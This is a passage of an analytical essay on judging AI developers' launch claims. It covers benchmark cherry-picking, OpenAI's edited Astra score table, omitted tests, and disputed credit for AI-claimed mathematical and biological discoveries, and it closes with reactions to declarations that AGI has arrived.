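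Some effort levels really are better than others, and a customer can choose them, so picking the best level isn't quite the same as picking the luckiest run. Astra's six scores in the Provider Adapter average 98.3%, so choosing the best one added 1.6 points. Some of that gain was probably luck, because more effort didn't reliably raise the score. ARC Prize could estimate how much by repeating the winning setting, since a lucky gain would mostly disappear.

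Averaging several runs avoids the problem. Artificial Analysis reports the average of three runs of all 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of complex command-line work. With a standard deviation of 2 points per run, the average of three runs has a standard deviation of 1.2 points and no upward bias.

Allowing several attempts at each task can also raise a score. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI reported both figures in its text and the lower one in its table.

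### The final edit

OpenAI published the Astra post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrew it, and restored it by late afternoon. Speaking to Fortune, it first blamed a bug in its publishing system, then an internet outage, and then said it couldn't disclose the reason but that it had nothing to do with the scores. Forlini compared archived copies of the post and found that OpenAI had changed several figures. It then changed some of them back.

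| Figure | First copy | Changed to | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol, newer ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
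| Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its "best estimate of available model performance". This plausibly explains the smaller changes. The FrontierMath percentages are all consistent with a set of 41 problems, so Sol's drop from 83% to 80.5% would be one problem. Fable 5.1's drop would be four problems, from 36 solved to 32. That is a lot for noise, but it could have happened if the two figures came from different settings.

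Chance explains the hallucination rates less well, because both models' rates fell together, by 2.2 and 2.8 points, and later rose together. A change in the questions or the grading would have that effect. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the system card had "barely any details about the evaluation" and didn't give the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't tell how easily chance could have produced a fall from 4.2% to 2%. The standard error of a 4.2% rate is 2 points with 100 items, which would make the fall unremarkable, but 0.6 points with 1,000 items, which would make chance an unlikely explanation.

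The row's name may also mislead. OpenAI says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, and 12.2% is about three times 4.2%. If that claim and this row refer to the same test, the rate is weak evidence of how often Astra invents facts about anything else.

Reuel and Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They said a company could do this quickly and that it was "better for their marketing". Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes, because the model, its settings and the grading often change until the last days before a launch. He wants companies to say what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

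The later copy of the post supports OpenAI's account more than the critics'. The three changes that attracted the most attention, to hallucination rates, FrontierMath and ExploitBench, no longer appeared in it. The changes that remained added 0.2 points to Astra's Terminal-Bench score and raised Anthropic's scores on HealthBench Professional. This looks more like a hurried edit than a plan, although anyone who copied the table on the evening of the launch got figures that flattered Astra.

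Honest corrections can still bias a table of scores if a team rechecks only its disappointing results, because it will find the errors that lowered its scores and miss the ones that raised them. Corrections can also leave two defensible figures. OpenAI told Fortune that Sol's 11.5% on the newer ExploitBench came from a reasoning level it doesn't sell for Sol. According to a footnote in the later post, Sol's 5.5% resulted from the test's 300-turn limit, which customers wouldn't face. Astra's 39.0% is about seven times the lower figure and a little over three times the higher one.

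### Astra on the outside indices

Astra's standing on Artificial Analysis's combined index, the Intelligence Index, changed twice within four days of the launch.

On version 4.1.1, which was current on launch day, Astra scored 61.2, Sol 60.9 and Fable 5.1 65.7. OpenAI's new flagship scored about the same as its old one. OpenAI included these unflattering scores in its own table.

The next day Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2. It removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that had become too easy, and added two tests of professional work. It also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers, to 40%. Fable 5.1 still led, but Astra was now four points ahead of Sol.

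Version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, introduced on 7 September, switched to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and replaced a banking support test with a test of automating business tasks. Astra had done worse than Sol on the banking test. On the new version, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first at 53, and Sol scored 47. Terminal-Bench accounts for nearly two of the six points between Astra and Sol, because it makes up 10% of the index and Astra led Sol on it by 19.2 points.

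Astra's score fell from 61 to 53 because the tests got harder, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. Its rank improved because the new mix of tests suited it better. Artificial Analysis said it had worked on the next full version for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable through recent launches. Astra gained on Sol as the weight of private tests rose. Developers can't train on private questions they have never seen, so this is some evidence that Astra's public scores weren't simply a product of training for the tests.

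The outdated result was still being reported after the index version that produced it had been replaced. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, written after OpenAI had abandoned the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, said that Astra's score was "completely flat" at 61 and that independent findings contradicted OpenAI's. It didn't mention that Astra had since tied for first. Sceptical figures, like promotional ones, need a date and a version number.

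Epoch AI's index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, ranked Astra first. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering. OpenAI had called Astra the best model for software engineering to date. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on Artificial Analysis's coding index, so OpenAI's claim has weaker support than Astra's lead in mathematics.

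A two-point lead on Epoch's index is small. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 158.7 to 164.4 for Sol, and Astra's is probably about as wide. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Fable 5 scored 162.5 when Anthropic launched it on 9 June, and 86 days at that rate would add 3.3 points, making 165.8. Astra's score of 166 is almost exactly on that trend. However remarkable its individual records were, Astra's overall score gave forecasters who already expected the trend to continue little reason to change their forecasts.

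### The o3 preview and Llama 4

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a reasoning model that it released the following April. ARC Prize tested the preview on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles. The preview scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. The released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was different from the preview. The released model used less compute, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview, but not the released model, on most of ARC Prize's public training puzzles, which ARC Prize provides for that purpose.

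FrontierMath scores showed a similar gap. OpenAI reported that the o3 preview scored above 25%, when other models scored below 2%, and said it had used aggressive compute settings. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more compute or a different selection of problems.

Anyone who took the December preview scores to describe the o3 that OpenAI released in April expected too much. The released o3 still topped Epoch's index at 147.1, about 4.4 points above o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. The preview was also a good guide to what OpenAI would sell within two years. By September 2026 the company listed 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for Sol, a model it was about to replace.

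When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating that would have put the model second on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Meta's post acknowledged that the rating belonged to an experimental version it had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when the site later tested it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the launch. The site let developers do this and publish only the result they liked. If all 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would still be about two standard deviations above the average through luck alone, though some of Meta's variants were presumably better than others at winning votes. The site's operators disputed parts of the study and argued that new votes soon correct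 a lucky start. That correction doesn't help if the developer releases a different model from the one it tested.

Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, according to Forlini, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. Even so, the released Maverick scored close to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Meta had claimed it beat on a range of benchmarks. On Epoch's index, Maverick scored 133.0, compared with 129.4 for the latest GPT-4o in the table and 135.8 for Gemini, with overlapping margins of error.

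### Reported and independent scores

Outside testers often get nearly the same result as the developer, but that rarely makes news. The table includes both kinds of case.

| Model and test | Figure at launch or preview | Outside figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, AutomationBench | 41.4% | 41.6% (Artificial Analysis) | Confirmed on private tasks |
| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 59.1% (Artificial Analysis) | Confirmed, slightly higher |
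| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in OpenAI's table | 55.8% | 52.0% (Artificial Analysis) | OpenAI's figure favoured its rival |
| Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 99.9% and 62.7% (ARC Prize) | Confirmed, but depends on the harness |
| Astra and Sol, DeepSWE | 74.1% and 72.7% | 68% and 72% (Artificial Analysis (2026)) | Order reversed |
| o3, ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% and 87.5% (preview, tested by ARC Prize) | 41% and 53% (release, ARC Prize) | Different model, less computing |
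| o3, FrontierMath | Over 25% (preview) | About 10% (release, Epoch AI) | Model and conditions differed |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Chatbot Arena | 2nd | 32nd | Different version |

AutomationBench, the business-task test that Artificial Analysis added to its index, is the most reassuring row for OpenAI because Artificial Analysis used 657 tasks that Zapier, the test's developer, keeps private. DeepSWE, a programming test, is the most troubling Astra row. OpenAI reported that Astra did slightly better than Sol on it, while Artificial Analysis found that Astra did slightly worse, so a forecaster should treat the two models as roughly equal on that test.

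The large gaps at the bottom of the table arose when a developer showed one model and released another. Where both sides tested the same model under similar conditions, the scores differ by six points or less. The cases in the table are hand-picked, so their average doesn't show how much to subtract from the next launch-day score.

### Tests missing from the launch

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that a seller's silence can be very informative. Suppose a developer knows its model's score on a test, can't lie about it, and can publish it for free. Before any announcement, buyers consider every score from 0 to 100 equally likely.

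If buyers assumed that a developer who published no score had an average score of 50, every developer with a higher score would publish. Only scores below 50 would remain hidden, so buyers would lower their estimate to 25. Developers with scores between 25 and 50 would then publish too, and buyers would lower their estimate again. This would continue until everyone but the worst developer had published and buyers assumed that any unpublished score was 0.

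In practice, a developer may not have run the test. Ronald Dye added this possibility in 1985. Let p be the chance that the developer has a score, and s the buyers' estimate after silence, with scores now on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers with scores below s stay silent, along with all those that have no score. Buyers therefore average the two groups:

s = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × s × s/2] / [(1 − p) + p × s], which gives s = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

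If p is 50%, silence lowers the estimate only from 0.50 to 0.41. If p is 90%, the estimate falls to 0.24, and if p is 99%, it falls to 0.09. A forecaster can therefore learn little from silence about an obscure test. Silence is much more informative when the developer has almost certainly run the test, provided that enough of its audience notices the omission.

Tech Trenches and EconoTimes (2026) noticed that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of valuable work. OpenAI had featured GDPval when it launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025. It very probably had a score for Astra or could easily have got one, so the argument implies a disappointing result.

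An outside test supports this. Artificial Analysis runs its own adaptation, GDPval-AA, and found Astra about 45 points below Sol on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. On the usual Elo scale, that means Astra's work would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol's. Astra also took far fewer steps per task (24, compared with Sol's 45), so it may have stopped too early. The missing row probably concealed a slight decline, which is far from evidence that Astra can't do such work.

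Artificial Analysis also found Astra worse than Sol at banking support, scientific programming and long-document reasoning, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's table has no separate rows for those tests, though it includes the overall index that covers them. In the row for Artificial Analysis's coding index, the table has no score for Fable 5.1, which led that index with 70 to Astra's 67. OpenAI may not have had the figure in time, and the same row shows Opus 5 scoring higher than Astra.

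Some gaps in a launch table have an innocent explanation. OpenAI says it left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of the biology and chemistry rows because they refuse most of the questions. To look for results that a developer may have dropped because they looked bad, a forecaster can keep the table from its previous launch and check which rows have disappeared.

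## Claims of mathematical and scientific discovery

Unlike a benchmark, a claimed discovery has no answer key, so specialists have to judge whether it is correct, whether anyone had already found it, and how much of the work the AI did.

A computer can sometimes determine whether a mathematical proof is correct. Mathematicians can write the proof in Lean, a programming language whose small core program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is new or who had the idea. It also checks the proof only against the statement that someone typed in. If that statement differs from the original problem, even a correct proof doesn't solve that problem, as members of the Lean community (2025) have warned on its forum.

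### Two gold medals in July 2025

An Olympiad problem falls between a benchmark question and a discovery, because the organisers know the answer but a person has to mark the proof. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each claimed to have solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was worth 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal.

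OpenAI announced its result on 19 July and DeepMind followed two days later. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, wrote on X that his company had waited because the Olympiad's board wanted results announced only after independent experts had verified them and the students had received their applause. Noam Brown of OpenAI said an organiser had asked his company only to wait until after the closing ceremony, which it did.

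The Olympiad's own markers graded DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI chose three former medallists to grade its solutions, but it also published the solutions in full, and users of the Lean community's forum were sharing a link to them by 20 July. Neither company's score has been overturned.

Even the official marking covered only the written answers. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisers couldn't validate how much computing the models used, whether people had helped, or whether the results were reproducible. In the same article, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled that his own gold medal had not equipped him to help the research mathematicians at Cambridge. His comparison was a fair warning about what the medals proved in 2025 but a poor guide to the following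 year, when an OpenAI model settled a problem that research mathematicians had failed to solve.

### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues them on a website and marks each one as open or solved.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, claimed on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and had partial results on eleven others. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom, whose site lists the problems, objected at once, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. He had marked problems as "open" when he personally didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers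 he had missed.

Hassabis called the episode embarrassing, and LeCun mocked OpenAI for believing its own hype. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts. The Decoder reports that one of them, Sébastien Bubeck, used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" even though he knew what GPT-5 had actually done.

The claim of novelty was entirely wrong. It also obscured a useful result, because forgotten proofs are hard to find in scattered papers with inconsistent terminology. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thought such searches were the most immediate use of AI in his field.

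Real solutions followed within months. By January 2026, several problems on Bloom's site had moved from open to solved, many with some credit to AI, Storyboard18 reported. In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which held that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had tried and failed to disprove the conjecture himself, told eWeek (*OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*) that the result impressed him. Forecasters who dismissed OpenAI's mathematical claims after October would have been wrong by May.

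In August, OpenAI published ten more results from Astra, then unreleased, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The post also promoted free ChatGPT access for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians. Experts who read the paper of nearly 250 pages told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. OpenAI had said in its press release that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". The company had again overstated novelty, though this time it had results of its own.

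In *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the journalist Harvey (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems Astra had failed to solve. Harvey also reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claims a publicly available Claude model reproduced about half of the results. If so, those results are weak evidence that Astra is ahead of its rivals. But Alpöge works for one of OpenAI's rivals, and a problem is easier once you know that it has a solution and whether to look for a proof or a counterexample.

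### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed somewhere goes to infinity in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, of which mathematicians had solved only one.

On 8 September 2026, five days after the Astra launch, OpenAI said that an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" had proved that blow-up can happen. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began on 1 September. OpenAI says the agents, copies of the model working semi-independently, found the proof after about 88 hours, and that Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean. The company ran around 10,000 agents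 at a time, which cost millions of dollars, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, and said it wouldn't claim the prize. The Next Web noted that OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had described the result on a press call before publishing the proof.

The proof covers the forced version of the problem, in which an outside force pushes the fluid. It counts as an answer under the official prize statement, which includes blow-up under a smooth force, but it leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force.

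Lean accepted the proof, which is strong evidence that it is correct, but the proof has been harder to follow than to check. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the 166-page paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two separate proofs. The mismatch therefore casts more doubt on the paper than on the theorem.

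The fiercest dispute is over credit. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had used language models to prove blow-up for the forced Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI heard about their method and then finished the work with a single recent prompt. Bubeck denied that OpenAI had used their work, according to the magazine's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Quanta Magazine found that both teams relied on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

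By OpenAI's own account, its staff directed the agents a good deal. They moved agents from other Millennium problems to this one and gave them a solution to the Euler problem. They also switched to a better version of the model partway through and used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to pass the most useful ideas between groups, including to the successful one.

An AI system produced a machine-checked proof of a Millennium problem in less than a week, which should impress a forecaster whichever side is right about the rumours. The dispute matters more for forecasting whether AI can choose a promising line of research for itself, since the agents may have needed a strong hint. The dispute may also make such questions harder to answer in future. Tao, in a comment quoted by Willison, warned that even a rumour can now trigger a huge AI effort on someone else's problem, which gives mathematicians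 a reason to stop sharing their ideas.

### The 722 manuscripts

Later in September OpenAI said its internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems, but didn't name them. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The claimed results included proofs of several famous conjectures. Altman wrote on X that "we are entering a new era of discovery now", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

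OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI credited an internal audit with catching the errors, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Scientific American credited outside experts.

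The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total. The true share with errors is probably higher, because checking hundreds of technical papers takes months. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

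If each family has one main result, about 156 of the 372 results have a Lean proof and 216 don't. If one in ten of the unformalised results were wrong, about 350 results would remain. If half were wrong, 264 would. A forecaster can therefore be quite pessimistic about the unchecked proofs and still conclude that the model solved many problems, provided that the Lean statements match the original questions.

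The importance of the problems is harder to judge. Several mathematicians suspected that the model itself, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had posed some of the questions, which were very specific. OpenAI didn't respond to Scientific American on this point. A question that nobody has asked before is trivially open, so the number of "open problems" solved means little without a judgement of each one's importance.

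Mathematicians also disagreed about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some texts as AI garbage, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed better citations in the papers he read. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release surpassed even the Navier–Stokes proof. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might benefit if the results made AGI look closer before its planned share offering.

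OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind their results, and not to use the results for marketing. OpenAI published estimates of the computing and said it had posed roughly 4,000 problems, but it did not disclose the prompts or the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answered one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems. Sutherland wants OpenAI to list the problems the model failed to solve, which would show whether it does worse on the important ones.

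Three more claims followed on 26 October, and OpenAI handled them differently. One was a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow the best algorithms for certain problems must be. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI released the proof with a Lean version and that three specialists will examine it, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. OpenAI also published a proof of a conjecture about waves that implies the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

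The third proof, which runs to 1,147 pages, was withheld. It concerns the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, which are part of another Millennium problem. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced of the proof before it is released. Until then, other mathematicians cannot check it, and forecasters should give the claim much less weight than the two published proofs.

### Disputed credit in biology

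On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

If the Copenhagen group is right about its own role, Claude's share of the discovery would be smaller, but the enzyme system could still be real and new to science. A full record of the conversations, together with dated laboratory notes, could show what the researchers knew before they consulted Claude and what it added.

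An earlier Anthropic claim was easier to test. *Claude accelerates protein design*, which Anthropic published in August, describes using Claude to design proteins that bind to chosen targets. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets, and 22% to 35% of its designs worked, compared with what Anthropic called a typical rate of 10% to 15%. Anthropic reported the results and supplied the comparison itself, but a laboratory can measure whether a protein binds without deciding who had the idea.

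### Problems fixed in advance

In most of these cases, the developer chose which successes to announce. A test fixed in advance removes that choice. In February 2026 a team of mathematicians ran First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose answers they kept encrypted until AI companies and others had submitted proofs. OpenAI tried all ten and, for some of them, chose the best of a few attempts (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Scientific American reported that experts began to question several credible-looking submissions almost as soon as the organisers released the answers. It also reported that the verdict after a second round with stricter rules was that language models were useful but deeply flawed research assistants.

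*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a larger test. Bloom picked 68 of 652 open problems on his website, choosing ones he considered both important and difficult. Each model got one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean. A separate program checked that the submission addressed the intended statement.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that only one of the five models in the first run, a pre-release version of Astra, solved any problems, and it solved two (3%). Epoch AI then reran the test with larger budgets and different set-ups, and Astra solved five problems at least once.

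| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on all its attempts, including 172 failures on other problems, to get five significant Erdős problems solved, or about $44,000 per solved problem. By leaving out the failures, a company could truthfully announce that its model had solved the five for as little as a few hundred dollars each. Repeated attempts also raised the total. At the success rates in the table, a single attempt at every problem would solve about 3.2 problems on average (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.33 + 0.33), even with the larger budgets.

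The official score probably understates what Astra could do in ordinary mathematics, because a Lean proof can take far more work than a written one. The unit-distance disproof took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the written proof could cite.

The score was also a poor predictor of progress over the next two months. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%), many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), though they did not work under a common budget. Because Bloom chose the problems in August, this figure is better evidence of progress than OpenAI's count of 372 families.

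### Which claims held

| Claim | Date | Support at the time | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, DeepMind | July 2025 | Official marking | Held |
| Olympiad gold, OpenAI | July 2025 | Published solutions, chosen markers | Held |
| Ten Erdős problems | October 2025 | Posts on X | Solutions weren't new |
| Ten research results | August 2026 | Long paper | Two used earlier ideas without proper citation |
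| Astra on 68 Erdős problems | September 2026 | Lean, fixed list and budget | Held |
| Navier–Stokes | September 2026 | Lean and a paper | Proof held, credit disputed |
| Enzyme system | September 2026 | Company announcement | Credit disputed |
| 372 families of results | October 2026 | Lean for some | Three manuscripts withdrawn, many unverified |

The results themselves were seldom wrong. Claims more often had to be scaled back because someone had already published the solution or a key idea, or because people had contributed more than the announcement suggested. On the day of an announcement, a forecaster should therefore be more suspicious of "first", "unsolved" and "on its own" than of "proved", especially when the developer has published a Lean proof.

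Outside grading and problem lists fixed in advance were also associated with claims that held up. They protect against different errors. Official markers at the Olympiad could confirm DeepMind's score but not how the model got it, while Epoch AI's fixed list showed the failures that a developer would normally leave out. These are only eight hand-picked cases, and developers are probably more willing to accept a strict check when they expect to pass, so their willingness is also informative.

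Giving accurate credit takes less work than producing a formal proof. Shortly before OpenAI's October release, Meta said that its Muse Spark model, used through an ordinary chat window, had helped mathematicians write six papers that solved five open problems. The mathematicians were co-authors, so they could say publicly what the model had contributed.

Mathematicians' papers offer evidence that doesn't depend on company announcements. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% of preprints credited it with a substantial research contribution. Some of that rise may reflect greater openness about using AI, but few of these authors had a commercial interest in promoting it.

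## Declarations that human-level AI has arrived

AI researchers don't agree on what AGI is, whereas mathematicians could argue about OpenAI's proofs because they agree on what a proof is. In the first week of September 2026, three industry leaders made public statements about AGI that are hard to reconcile.

### One week in September

Altman spoke first, calling AGI "very poorly defined" in Sources' 1 September podcast episode, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*. He said he was inclined to dismiss it as an "irrelevant marketing term". According to Information Age, he also thought that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it would not matter.

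Two days later, at the Astra briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reproduces these quotes from a report in The New Stack. Brockman suggested that people would one day date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he didn't answer yes or no, but said the word no longer triggered anything in a contract.

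OpenAI's official account was limited to benchmark scores, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), but editors put Brockman's personal opinion in their headlines. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads the remark as a historical claim, like saying the first smartphone began the smartphone era, and nobody can test such a claim for years.

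On Saturday 5 September, Chase Lochmiller joined in. He runs Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and he called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang replied on Sunday that "AGI has arrived", without defining the term. According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Huang first wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on 300,000 Nvidia chips, then deleted that post and said 100,000, adding that another 400,000 were on the way.

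Fortune counted this as Huang's third such declaration. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was already here, but his standard was modest, requiring only an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. On an earnings call in August, he called AGI a senseless milestone, according to TechSpot.

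Brockman shared Huang's post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one" (full quote in Business Today). On launch day he had thought the era might begin with this model. By Sunday his claim was vague enough to hold even if Astra disappointed.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that same Sunday. He argued that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. Pachocki and Huang both thought that Astra was a big step, but they recommended opposite things, and The Next Web presents their views as opposites.

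### The replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called Astra impressive and probably a genuine advance in his tentative first reaction, which was copied into a forum thread (gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*). He didn't think the ARC-AGI-3 result proved AGI, and he wanted to know whether Astra would do as well on open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that enthusiasts had received early access while sceptics hadn't. He was harsher about Huang's post, which he called an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

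Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things "that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". This is a good reply because someone could test it in an afternoon. But it is consistent with Brockman's prediction in the spring that AGI would be "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. He and Walsh could agree about everything Astra can and can't do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

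Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But that is a reason to withhold judgement, since it would equally prevent anyone from concluding that Astra falls short.

ARC Prize saw "meaningful progress towards generalization" but didn't claim AGI. This was consistent with its statement at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI.

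Ben Goertzel, who helped found AGI research as a field, has used Astra. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that it only does faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is a reason not to call Astra superhuman. Joscha Bach, another pioneer, objects that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet before it could reason. Bach's standard concerns how a system learns, so a model could fail it even if it could do every job in the economy.

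### The case that AGI is already here

Some researchers with no product to sell had accepted the claim long before Astra. In February 2026, *Nature* published an argument for it by four academics at the University of California San Diego: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science and policy.

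They start from how people judge one another. People credit a stranger with general intelligence after a conversation and some evidence of competence in different areas, without testing him on every possible task or looking inside his head. The authors then drop requirements that no individual person meets, such as freedom from error or mastery of every field. They don't require a working body either, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

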